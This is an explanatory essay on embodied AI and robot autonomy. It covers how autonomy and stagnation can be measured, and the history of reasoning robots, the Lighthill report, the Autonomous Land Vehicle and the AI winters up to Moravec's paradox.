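# Why embodied AI could stall, and why full robot autonomy is hard

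## What embodied AI is, and what would count as autonomy or stagnation

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts through a physical machine, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a car. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026), a paper on an automotive engineering congress, defines it for non-specialists as AI "that can do something physical". Researchers have built such machines since the 1960s, but robots that work unaided in homes, streets and ordinary workplaces have repeatedly arrived later than their builders promised. Robot learning improved quickly in 2025 and 2026, yet people in the field still disagree about how far off such robots are. Much of that disagreement depends on what they mean by a robot working on its own and by a stall.

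The terminology is not quite settled. The Stanford textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses "physical AI" as another name for embodied AI. The monograph *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes the two, counting controllers with no single body, such as a network of traffic signals, as physical AI and agents whose bodies exist only in simulation as embodied AI. Promises about robots concern real machines, so the narrower sense, AI in a physical body, is the useful one for judging them.

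### One can, one refrigerator

*Universal Manipulation Exoskeleton* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot on a mobile base that fetches a full, unopened can of drink from a refrigerator and puts it on a table. The task takes about a minute and a half, and the robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials.

The robot first faces the table and senses whether a can is already there. Its cameras supply only grids of coloured dots, so the software has to pick out cans, handles and shelves and work out where each one is. The robot also measures the angles of its joints and the torque (twisting force) on them. The torque shows how hard objects are pushing against the robot.

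The next step is planning. If the table is empty, the robot has to turn around, open the refrigerator, and keep one arm on the heavy door while the other reaches for the can. The software on Liang and colleagues' robot extracted this sequence from 157 demonstrations, without anyone writing it by hand.

Movement means turning the intention into motor commands and correcting them along the way. Gammelli and colleagues call the whole cycle See-Think-Act, but they warn that it rarely runs as a single loop. In their example of a small drone, the software each second detects objects about 30 times, updates its 3D map about twice, replans the path about 10 times and corrects the flight about 200 times. A robot arm needs room for its elbow as well as its hand. Liang and colleagues trained one version of their software on hand positions alone, with no data on the rest of the arm or on torque. That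 version never got a can out of the door shelf, mainly because the gripper or the wrist camera hit something.

Then the fingers touch the can, and errors that cost nothing a moment ago start to matter. A weak grip lets the can slide and a strong one dents it, and a nudge of one centimetre puts the plan out of date. Torque readings ought to help here. On this errand, though, a version without them still succeeded 18 times out of 20, and one trial in twenty is too small a difference to conclude anything from. (Torque mattered far more when the same robot had to flip a box against a wall: 17 successes in 20 with it, none without.)

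If the can slips anyway, a machine that only replays a fixed motion will carry an empty hand to the table. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of robot tests, includes a task that tests recovery from a failed grasp. The robot starts with an empty gripper beside a bottle it has just failed to grasp, and it has to adjust, lift the bottle clear of the shelf and hold it steady for three seconds. When someone took the can from Liang and colleagues' robot while it was carrying it, the robot lowered its arms, went back to the refrigerator and resumed from there.

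Robots were already doing tasks like these in demonstrations by 2010. Popular Science's *Faithful Willow Garage Robot Taught to Fetch Beer from Fridge* (2010) describes how Willow Garage's PR2 robot opened a refrigerator, found the right beer with image recognition software and delivered it to the person who had ordered it on a web page. Judging progress only by whether a robot has ever done the task would therefore show none between 2010 and 2026. It is more informative to ask how often the robot succeeds, whose kitchen it is working in, and who is standing by to help.

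The errand also combines three skills that people tend to lump together. Locomotion is moving one's own body over the ground without falling. Navigation is working out where one is and getting somewhere else. Manipulation is moving or changing objects by contact, which here means the door and the can. Robots have progressed at very different speeds in these skills. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reported that a humanoid in Beijing ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human ever has. Yet Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics startup Physical Intelligence, told the same newsletter that picking up a Coke can is "very, very difficult". Brian Machado, who runs the robot maker Bracket Bot, said dancing is easier because "the floor doesn't do anything." *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) points out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room,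 but not when it reaches for a glass. A video of a backflip is therefore good evidence about a robot's locomotion, but almost no evidence about whether it can pick up the can.

### Where a policy comes from

A robot's policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Gammelli and colleagues write it as π(u | x), where x is the state, such as the positions of the arm and a can, and u is an action. Given x, the policy yields either one action or a probability for each possible action.

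Engineers can write the policy by hand, usually as a set of modules. *Go Fetch* (Blomqvist, Breyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that combined perception, localization, navigation, motion planning and grasping in this way to find a common object in an office, pick it up and deliver it. A hand-written program is attractive because its author can inspect every rule, but the author also has to foresee whatever the robot will run into.

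Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations. A person operates the robot through the task, often hundreds of times, while a computer records what the robot sensed and what the person made it do. Training then adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions likely, by maximizing the sum of log π(u | x) over all the recorded pairs. People can demonstrate things they could not specify, such as how firmly to hold a wet cup, an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a survey unrelated to the monograph of the same name. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, notes that nobody has to design a score and that the robot does less risky experimenting. The weakness is that the demonstrations may not cover every situation. If no demonstrator ever dropped the can, the recordings contain nothing about picking it up off the floor.

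Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using a score called the reward. As the robot acts, it collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and training shifts the policy toward actions that raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Here γ is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A reward such as "one point when the can stands on the table" is clear but nearly useless at the start of training, because a robot moving at random would almost never earn the point and might well damage the refrigerator.

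Fine-tuning is further training of a general model on data from one task. The general model is now often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which, in Anthropic's description, maps camera images and an instruction directly to arm motions. To teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, Physical Intelligence fine-tuned on 176 successful examples, or around eight hours of data, according to Understanding AI. Such a success shows that the model can learn this task from that much data, but not how well the robot would do a chore it wasn't trained on.

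### Autonomy as a matter of degree

A factory welding robot runs for years with hardly any help, but roboticists hesitate to call it autonomous. Gammelli and colleagues explain that engineers have arranged the factory so that the robot rarely encounters anything unexpected. They call this automation, and reserve "autonomy" for machines that have to make decisions while assuming less about their surroundings.

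*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), from the US standards institute NIST, defines a fully autonomous machine as one that accomplishes its mission "within a defined scope, without human intervention" while it adapts to conditions. That scope can be so narrow that a robot that fetches one brand of can in one kitchen could qualify. NIST therefore describes a machine by the complexity of its mission and its environment as well as by its independence from people. Here, autonomy means doing a task in its real setting without a person controlling or rescuing the machine, and the main test is how often people have to step in.

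Success rate is the share of attempts that end with the can on the table. It is the measure research papers report most readily, but small samples make it less precise than it looks. With 19 successes in 20 trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 75% to 99.9%.

Interventions per hour measures how often a person has to step in. In *Habilis-β* (2026), the company Tommoro Robotics argues that single-trial success rates don't show what happens in long operation, because someone carefully resets the scene before each attempt. Its engineers had a humanoid repeat a logistics task for an hour, then divided the running time by the number of interventions to get the mean time between them. Tommoro's own model completed 124 tasks and averaged 137 seconds between interventions, or about 26 interventions an hour and one for every five tasks completed. Physical Intelligence's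 π0.5 completed 19 tasks and averaged 46 seconds, or about 78 interventions an hour and four for every task completed.

How long each intervention lasts also matters. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines an intervention rate as the average share of time steps during which an intervention is active. Measures like this can make a robot seem more independent than it is. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), a walking robot navigated by itself for over 90% of mission time, and most interventions meant steering it by hand for less than 20 seconds. A person still had to be in the forest or connected remotely to take over.

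Range of conditions is how much can change before performance drops, such as a different kitchen, a bottle instead of a can, or evening light. Understanding AI notes that many past demonstrations were so brittle that a change of lighting could make them fail. Speed compared with a person is the easiest of the four to measure, but in a home it is often the least important because, as Rivière and Denain observe, the owner can leave while the robot works. They also include cost, which determines whether anyone buys the robot but is little evidence of whether it works alone.

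Interventions also differ in who controls the robot's movements. In teleoperation, a person controls them directly from a distance. In remote assistance, a distant person gives advice or approval while the machine keeps control of its own movements. In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the chair of the committee behind the best-known scale of driving automation gives the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which would have to cross a double yellow line to get past. If someone in an operations centre steers the car around with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the car counts as Level 3 on the scale. If the person sends instructions and the car performs the manoeuvre, that is remote assistance, and the car counts as Level 4. The vocabulary of the British standards body BSI (2023) makes the same distinction, excluding driving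 and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance.

In the kitchen, an operator is teleoperating the robot when they close its gripper through a headset, and assisting it when they tap the right can on a screen. Viewers of a video usually cannot tell whether an operator is teleoperating, assisting, or not involved at all. Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event in October 2024, and Understanding AI judges it "pretty clear" that people were controlling them remotely. Such an event shows that the hardware is good enough to serve drinks, but the robot's policy plays little part in it.

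An invented example shows how far success rate and autonomy can come apart. Two robots each spend ten hours fetching cans.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Cans delivered | 90 | 90 |
| Deliveries in which a remote operator took the controls | 40 | 0 |
| Failures after which a person had to reset the robot | 10 | 2 |
| Interventions per hour | 5 | 0.2 |
| Kitchens | one, familiar from training | ten, all new |
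| Time per fetch (a person needs 20 seconds) | 1 minute | 3 minutes |

Both robots have a 90% success rate. Robot A completed only 50 deliveries without help, and it needs help every 12 minutes on average. Robot B needs help every five hours, so one attendant could look after a whole fleet. However, Robot A is three times as fast and would look better in a video.

### What a stall would look like

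Strictly, stagnation means several years in which robots hardly become more reliable or general despite continued effort. People also use the word when robots keep improving but don't become good enough to use, and when investors leave. Each of these can happen without the others, and each has to be judged on different evidence.

Good evidence that research results had stopped improving would be flat scores on success, interventions and range of conditions when well-funded groups repeated the same tests over several years. Such records are scarce because physical trials are expensive. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes a cheaper substitute, RoboArena, which has volunteers compare pairs of policies and ranks them with a chess-style rating. But this rating only orders policies relative to one another, so by itself it cannot show whether the whole field has improved. Teams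 can also game it. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered as evaluators and then often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. A flat success rate can also hide progress. A robot that used to miss a can altogether and now drops it near the table has improved, but its success rate is unchanged. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends that researchers report the types of failure and how often each occurs, because it counts a change in either as progress.

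The signs are different if results improve but stay below what use requires. Test scores rise, but trial deployments don't become lasting ones and the number of attendants per robot doesn't fall. Going from 80% to 95% on the can is a real advance, yet a household that wants ten cans a day would still see a failure about every other day. At 99.9%, it would see one about every hundred days. A few years without products is weak evidence of stagnation, because a slow start is normal. Understanding AI quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying he has rarely seen a new technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in under ten years.

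A single result can be evidence both that research has not plateaued and that robots are not yet useful enough. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 manipulation tasks, including opening doors and peeling an orange, that were meant to force an advance in the state of the art. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence demonstrated robots doing ten of them. Holson admitted in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots with simple grippers and no sense of touch could do. But the robots succeeded only 52% of the time, and on almost all of the tasks they took four to ten times as long as a person.

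An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after expectations are missed. The term dates from 1984, when the AI researchers Roger Schank and John McDermott warned that enthusiasm for AI could give way to pessimism, then budget cuts, then the end of serious research. Evidence of a winter in robotics would be several consecutive years of falling investment, together with cancelled government programmes and laboratories closing for lack of funds. A single bankruptcy would not be enough. A winter can also begin while results are still improving, since investors can tire of steady progress that earns no money. Once they leave, progress may well stop because hardly anyone is working on the problem, so flat results from those years are poor evidence that the problem itself was too hard.

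## Early reasoning robots and the first AI winter, 1966 to 1979

The first AI winter followed about a decade of confident predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) described letters that "able and respected scientists" had written to Lighthill in 1972. Some of them thought an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s.

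Most of these predictions were about thinking. Simon's, taken literally, covers plumbing and cooking as well, and would have come due in 1985.

### Shakey

The Life article was about Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California developed from 1966 to 1972, mainly with money from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the project's technical reports. In the first, the team set out to build an automaton that could "function independently in realistic environments". They decided against an arm because they considered delicate grasping irrelevant to the problems they cared about. They also planned no extensive research on vision, since existing methods looked good enough. But Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) recall in *Shakey*, a retrospective partly by the robot's builders, that hardly any usable vision software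 existed, so the team had to write its own.

Shakey was an electronics rack on wheels, with a television camera, a range finder and whisker-like touch sensors. A mainframe computer controlled it by radio. It worked in about half a dozen rooms containing large boxes and wedges, which the team painted red, grey or white. Uniform overhead lighting removed most of the shadows, and the floor tiles were plain. But when the camera pointed steeply downward, a program that looked for obstacles still picked up the texture of the tiles and reported obstacles that weren't there.

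Each of Shakey's vision routines did one task, such as finding a box's exact position, rather than interpreting the whole scene. The box routine needed the box's rough position to start with, and at least two of the box's lower corners had to be in view. It then used Shakey's map to work out where the wall met the floor in the picture, erased everything above that line, and searched the rest for the box.

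The map was a list of logical statements, such as INROOM(BOX1, R2), which meant that box 1 was in room 2. The team built several layers of control on top of this model. The lowest layer turned the wheels and tilted the camera. The next contained ready-made skills, such as going through a door or pushing a box, which repeated until they succeeded or ran out of options. Above these, a planner called STRIPS chained skills together to reach a goal, and a program called PLANEX carried out the plan and checked for problems.

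### A two-step plan

STRIPS described every action by its preconditions (what must be true beforehand), a delete list (what stops being true) and an add list (what becomes true). Nilsson's example needs only two actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Delete | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOTHRU(d, r1, r2): go through door d from room r1 to room r2 | Robot in r1; d connects r1 and r2 | Robot in r1 | Robot in r2 |
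| PUSHTHRU(b, d, r1, r2): push object b through door d from r1 to r2 | Robot and b in r1; d connects r1 and r2 | Robot in r1; b in r1 | Robot in r2; b in r2 |

The robot starts in room R1, and BOX1 is in room R2. Door D1 connects the two rooms. The goal is to have a box in R1.

STRIPS first tries to prove that the goal is already true. The proof fails because INROOM(BOX1, R1) is missing, so STRIPS looks for an action whose add list could supply that fact, and finds PUSHTHRU. To push the box from R2 into R1, the robot has to be in R2 with it. The robot is in R1, so INROOM(ROBOT, R2) becomes the next subgoal. GOTHRU can supply it, and GOTHRU's preconditions already hold because D1 leads from R1 to R2.

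STRIPS now works forwards, applying GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) to the model, which deletes INROOM(ROBOT, R1) and adds INROOM(ROBOT, R2). This makes the preconditions of PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1) true. Applying PUSHTHRU puts both the robot and the box in R1, so STRIPS can prove the goal. The finished plan is to go through the door, then push the box back through it.

So far, the system has only manipulated symbols. A physical robot also needs a way to cope when the floor doesn't match its model, and PLANEX was designed for this. In one experiment that the SRI team planned, someone would put an unknown box in front of a door while Shakey was on its way to another room. The camera was supposed to find the box, the software to add it to the model, and PLANEX to reuse the same general plan with a different door. The design was impressive for 1971 and went beyond what a machine replaying fixed motions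 could do.

Shakey was also extremely slow. Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, wrote that on "a very good day" it could make and carry out block-pushing plans over a period of hours. National Museums Scotland gives its speed as two metres per hour. Edward Feigenbaum, another AI pioneer, guessed in the 2017 retrospective that Shakey never covered a kilometre in its career. These accounts describe a robot far from independent in realistic surroundings, though they don't give a success rate.

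### Why a bigger world was so much harder

STRIPS had few actions to choose from when it planned how to fetch the box. Suppose a robot has 10 possible actions at every moment and needs a plan of 20 steps. There are then 10²⁰ possible sequences, because n choices at each of r steps give nʳ sequences. This rapid growth is called the combinatorial explosion. A computer that checked a million sequences per second would need 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 3 million years, to check them all. The largest computer that SRI could have bought from the manufacturer DEC in 1966 did 250,000 additions per second. Faster hardware helps little, because a computer a thousand times as fast can only search plans three steps longer in the same time.

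The usual remedy is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for ignoring unpromising choices. STRIPS used one when it searched only through actions that would supply a missing fact. If a heuristic could safely discard eight of the ten actions at every step, about a million sequences (2²⁰) would remain, and the search would take one second. But someone has to find a rule that discards the right eight, and a rule that works for pushing boxes may be useless for making tea.

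The frame problem is the problem of stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set it out in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), using the example of a person who looks up a telephone number and then calls it. To prove that this would work, they had to add an assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after someone looks up a number in the telephone book. People take this for granted, but in McCarthy and Hayes's logic each action could in principle affect each fact, so n actions and m changeable facts might require n × m such statements. Twenty actions and a thousand facts could mean 20,000 statements, nearly all of them recording that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

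STRIPS got around this by assuming that whatever is not on an action's delete list stays true. Kuipers and colleagues call its rules "a practical solution" to the frame problem, and most modern planners still use them or something derived from them. But the assumption fails when the lists are incomplete. If there is a cup on the box, PUSHTHRU as written changes the box's location in the model to R1 but leaves the cup's location as R2. Shakey's builders could mostly avoid such errors because they chose what was in the rooms.

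### Freddy

Unlike Shakey, which had no arm, Freddy was built around a hand. Researchers at Edinburgh developed several versions from 1969 to 1976. The best-known version had two cameras and two gripping plates that hung from a frame above a movable table. In *A Versatile Computer-Controlled Assembly System*, Ambler, Barrow and colleagues (1973) tipped a heap of parts onto the table, and the machine sorted and assembled them. It built a peg with rings, a seven-part toy car and a six-part toy ship. It also built both the car and the ship from one mixed heap.

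The parts had to be rigid, light in colour and easy to tell apart, and the table was dark. For each new toy, the researchers spent about two hours showing the machine the parts and another four or so programming the assembly. After that it worked unassisted, taking an hour or two to find and assemble the parts, and succeeded about nine times in ten. (National Museums Scotland says the car and boat in a surviving film took about 16 hours in total.)

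Freddy's software had two halves, and one coped with mistakes much better than the other. The half that sorted the parts used the cameras. If it couldn't recognize anything in the heap, it pulled at a part that stuck out. If that failed, it grabbed the heap halfway up, and as a last resort it pushed the hand straight through. Ambler and colleagues reported that this never failed if the machine had enough time. The half that fitted the parts together worked by touch alone, following a fixed sequence of hand positions that a programmer had written. It could correct small errors of position but could not recover from an accident. The University of Edinburgh later described this way of programming as very tedious and lacking in generality.

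Freddy was fairly autonomous on its own table, but it could handle only a tiny range of conditions, and a person had to extend that range one toy at a time.

### The Lighthill report

By 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded British university research, was receiving more and more applications for work on AI. It asked an outsider for an opinion: James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers and completed his survey in July 1972. The council published it early the next year with several replies.

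Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people at particular jobs, such as reading print or assembling products. Category C used computers to study the central nervous system, including the psychology of language and vision. Category B was "building robots", but Lighthill's definition of a robot was unusual: a device built to mimic human functions rather than to do anything useful. It included chess programs but not the welding machines in car factories. He thought category B was worth funding mainly if it contributed to the other two.

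He found respectable though disappointing progress in A and C. He was scathing about B. Computers took discouragingly long to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes, even against a fairly plain background. The engineering needed for hand-eye coordination, at a level he compared to an octopus rather than a human, was "repellingly formidable". He identified the combinatorial explosion as the general cause of disappointment. Programs solved problems only when people had put in a lot of knowledge about the subject, and he saw no sign of a general-purpose program that could do without it.

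McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, answered that Lighthill had left out the field's main activity, the study of how to represent information and solve problems, whether or not the results were useful or resembled a brain. He added that AI researchers had recognized the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. That is true, but it is a weak defence because recognizing the problem did not solve it.

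McCarthy's reply about aircraft was better. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system, built with conventional control engineering, that outperformed human pilots. McCarthy pointed out that the system got its exact position from radio signals, and that the runway was straight and guaranteed to be clear. He said that landing on a dirt strip with potholes and cows would need AI, as would driving a car in an uncontrolled environment, for which AI techniques were "not nearly ready". He also conceded that some inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions that proved wrong, and he wished they would be more guarded.

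Donald Michie, who led the Edinburgh robot work, objected to Lighthill's methods as well as his conclusion. He wrote that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers but hadn't asked for their opinions, and had visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robotics experiments. Michie compared a laboratory robot to a wind tunnel, which isn't judged by whether it can fly. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, gave the most practical argument for having robots, which was that researchers hadn't realized how messy raw pictures of real objects were until they fed them to computers. Shakey's floor tiles are a good example.

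Lighthill's own forecasts had a mixed record. He reported a general view that highly general systems able to learn from a large store of knowledge would not arrive in the 20th century, and they didn't. But he called handwriting recognition "completely out of reach", and by the late 1990s computers were reading handwritten cheques and addresses in bulk.

### The cuts and their causes

In Britain the report badly damaged confidence in AI, including at the council that had commissioned it, and the effect lasted almost a decade. Williams, Galanos and Yang (2024), in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, call the following years "a lean time". Funding didn't stop immediately, since work on Freddy continued until 1976, but by 1979 Edinburgh's Department of Artificial Intelligence had only four academic staff.

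Technical failure was part of the reason. The Freddy robot's assembly of a toy car and ship was published a year after Lighthill finished writing, but it probably would not have changed his mind, because the robot succeeded thanks to detailed instructions for each toy. Even Sutherland, who defended the field, thought much of the British work was about seven years behind the American work.

Politics mattered too. Edinburgh was pressing the council for an expensive American computer, and Lighthill argued that a poorer country such as Britain had to be choosier about research than the United States. The researchers were also divided. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of the founders of AI at Edinburgh, shared Lighthill's doubts about robotics as technology and valued AI mainly for what it could reveal about the human mind. The slump also affected work outside robotics at Edinburgh, where researchers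 had helped lay the foundations of the programming language Prolog. Competition from Japan prompted the government to restore funding in 1983 through a programme called Alvey, although the combinatorial explosion was still unsolved.

In the United States, Shakey was the clearest casualty among robots. Kuipers and colleagues write that the project ended in 1972 because "the funding climate had changed", not for lack of ideas. They were close to the project, which gave them reason to favor this explanation, but they also admit that Shakey fell short of its original aims.

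In 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Congress loosened the wording a year later, but the amendment probably made open-ended research harder to justify. Historians often cite it, but it doesn't fully explain the end of Shakey. SRI had proposed the robot for reconnaissance, and the project moved to a more powerful computer in 1970 and ran for two more years. According to Feigenbaum, ARPA shifted its AI funding from robotics toward speech understanding and knowledge-based systems, and SRI went on to work on both.

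The contrast between Britain and the United States is probably the best evidence about what caused the first AI winter. Robots in both countries were slow and limited to narrow tasks, but Britain lost confidence in most of the field, while the American agency moved its money to other parts of it. Technical disappointment explains why reasoning robots were vulnerable, but how much other AI research lost support with them depended on who controlled the money.

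### Factory robots without AI

Industrial robots spread during the same years. The first, Unimate, began work in a car factory in 1961, moving hot metal. In 1969 General Motors installed spot-welding robots at its plant in Lordstown, Ohio, and Kawasaki began building Unimates under licence in Japan. These machines repeated stored movements in factories that engineers had arranged around them. They had no model of the world and made no plans.

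## Military robots, expert systems and the second AI winter, 1980 to 1995

Ten years after the Lighthill report, DARPA proposed in *Strategic Computing* (1983) a five-year machine intelligence programme costing about $600 million. The agency had funded Shakey under its earlier name, ARPA. Japan had recently started a national project to build computers for AI, and the American government saw that project as a challenge to its technological dominance, according to the encyclopedia article *Strategic Computing Initiative*.

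The planners picked three military applications whose demands they hoped would "pull" the research along: an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, a system to help naval commanders run a battle, and a self-driving vehicle. On a reconnaissance mission, the vehicle would cross up to 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 km/h, revise its route on the way, and identify and report targets.

DARPA openly acknowledged that the vehicle needed technology far beyond the state of the art. Its planners estimated that the navigation software would have to process 7,000 rules a second, while existing programs of that kind managed 50 to 100. The vision software would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, at least 250 times what the most powerful conventional computers could do. The computers also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and draw less than a kilowatt. Other contractors would have to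 invent this technology while engineers were already building the vehicle. Roland (2002) found in his history of the program, *Strategic Computing*, that DARPA signed the contracts in the wrong order. Several of the vision researchers who were supposed to supply technology for the vehicle started work only after its first public demonstration.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) near Denver. It was an eight-wheeled box, ten feet high, with a colour video camera. From late 1985 it also had a laser scanner that measured distances.

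Its engineers explained how it found the road in Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues (1987), *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle*. They had noticed that the pavement at the test site was bluish and the dirt beside it reddish. For each dot in the picture, the computer therefore calculated

Z = 0.5 × R − 0.5 × B

where R and B are the dot's brightness in red and in blue. A low Z meant road. To decide how low, the computer sampled dots where the previous picture suggested the road should be, and set a cut-off from them. It then traced the outline of the road and, assuming flat ground, worked out where the edges lay in front of the vehicle. This took just over two seconds per picture. At top speed the ALV could travel as much as 18 metres between one picture and the next.

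Shadows were a problem because R and B are both small in anything dark enough, so Z is close to zero whatever the object's colour. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sunlit road has R = 100 and B = 120, so Z is −10, and sunlit dirt has R = 160 and B = 90, so Z is 35. A cut-off of 5 separates the two. But a ditch in deep shade might have R = 20 and B = 20, so Z is 0 and the computer labels it as road. Turk and colleagues reported this error with shaded bushes and ditches. By 1987 they had designed and tested a remedy but had not yet used it to drive the vehicle.

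Roland writes that other things besides shadows confused the software, including low autumn sun glittering on polished pebbles in the tarmac, dirt from heavy vehicles, and patches from road repairs. The same system could find the edge of the road in one test and miss it in the next. The engineers also could not find one method that worked everywhere. One that had done well in the laboratory sometimes modeled the road as folding back under itself. Its replacement worked only on flat ground, the next worked on hills but not on curves, and a fourth worked on curves but ran too slowly on the onboard computers.

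Even so, the ALV improved quickly.

| Demonstration | What the ALV did | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Followed about 1 km of fairly straight road | 3.5 km/h on average |
| November 1985 | Took a sharp curve, stopped at a junction, turned round and drove back | up to 10 km/h |
| June 1986 | Drove 4.5 km, including a near-hairpin bend | up to 10 km/h |
| October 1986 | Steered around obstacles; reached its top speed on a clear stretch | up to 20 km/h |
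| November 1987 | Drove around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h | up to 20 km/h, 14 on average |

In the first of these, the rules allowed the vehicle to drive blind for up to a quarter of the way, and it did so for 146 metres. By the summer of 1987, it had used software from the Hughes company to choose its own route across open country from a digital map and drive around gullies, bushes and rocks. This was much harder, and Roland writes that no autonomous vehicle had done it before.

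The day after the November 1987 demonstration, a review panel visited the site. One member, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University, praised the engineers but called the programme "too much demo-driven". Martin Marietta had been looking for techniques that would get it through the next demonstration, and had little time to test riskier ideas from the universities. DARPA dropped the planned milestones and offered the ALV to researchers as a shared test vehicle, but few wanted to go to Denver. The first phase had cost over $13 million, and keeping the vehicle available would cost another $3–4 million a year. The army had no use for it. One officer objected that it was huge, slow and painted white, which made it an easy target. DARPA cancelled the ALV in April 1988.

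The ALV was far from driving at 60 km/h over open country, so DARPA had good reason to doubt that it would soon be useful. But its results were still improving. It lost its funding because it was expensive and had no customer.

### Expert systems and Lisp machines

Robots were a small part of the AI boom of the 1980s. Most of the commercial excitement was about expert systems, programs that reason from a specialist's rules. DARPA described them in its plan as perhaps the "most stunning" recent advance. Brooks recalls in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that they "were going to capture all the knowledge of experts" and let companies lay off workers.

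To build an expert system, programmers interview a specialist and write down what they learn as if-then rules. A general program then compares the rules with the facts of a case. When all of a rule's conditions hold, the program adds the rule's conclusion to the facts, which may make another rule apply. Suppose one rule is that if a car won't start and its lights are dim, the battery is flat, and another is that if the battery is flat, the owner should charge it. The program gets from the two symptoms to the advice in two steps. It can also list the rules it used, which was an attraction of these systems.

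The weakness is that the program has no knowledge of cars beyond its rules. In 1984 John McCarthy described the same weakness in the medical program MYCIN. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the gut, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died of diarrhoea long before then.

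Such systems were also expensive to maintain. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used XCON to check that customers' orders included all the necessary parts. Elliot Soloway and two colleagues reported in 1987 that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, that about half of them changed every year, and that making the changes was getting harder. XCON was one of the successes, and a company with less to gain from its system had little reason to keep paying for such upkeep.

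Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, computers designed for Lisp, the language most American AI researchers used. DARPA planned to buy 25 to 40 of them a year. The market collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations had become fast enough to run Lisp for much less money. Lisp Machines Inc., one of the main manufacturers, went bankrupt that year. The collapse was a failure of specialized hardware and would probably have happened even if the software had been excellent. Disappointment with expert systems themselves grew more gradually.

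Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in the same year. He wanted to concentrate the money on the most promising technologies and, according to *Strategic Computing Initiative*, did not believe that AI was "the next wave". DARPA still continued the Strategic Computing programme, and spent over $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, according to the defence publication War on the Rocks.

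There is only weak evidence that the expert-systems bust caused the setbacks in robotics. The original ALV ran on an image processor and ordinary Intel boards, not on Lisp machines, and the reasons Roland gives for its cancellation are specific to that project. Robotics did suffer from sharing a sponsor with the rest of AI. In a 1986 budget crisis, before the Lisp market collapsed, Carnegie Mellon lost the second of its two planned test vehicles and an option on three more. But the university kept its first vehicle running after DARPA cancelled the ALV, and by 1992 DARPA had a new programme for autonomous military vehicles, this time with the army's full support. The winter lasted about four years for this line of work, and research continued throughout.

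### Moravec's paradox

By the late 1980s a program could work out the parts list for a large computer, but an eight-ton vehicle with a rack of processors could mistake a ditch for a road. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, generalised from such contrasts in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility. This is now known as Moravec's paradox.

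Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die, so natural selection has made these skills extremely efficient. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People find it hard because they have not yet evolved to do it well, so a machine needs relatively little to match them. You On AI's *Moravec's Paradox* quotes him calling deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", which works only because much older sensory and motor knowledge supports it.

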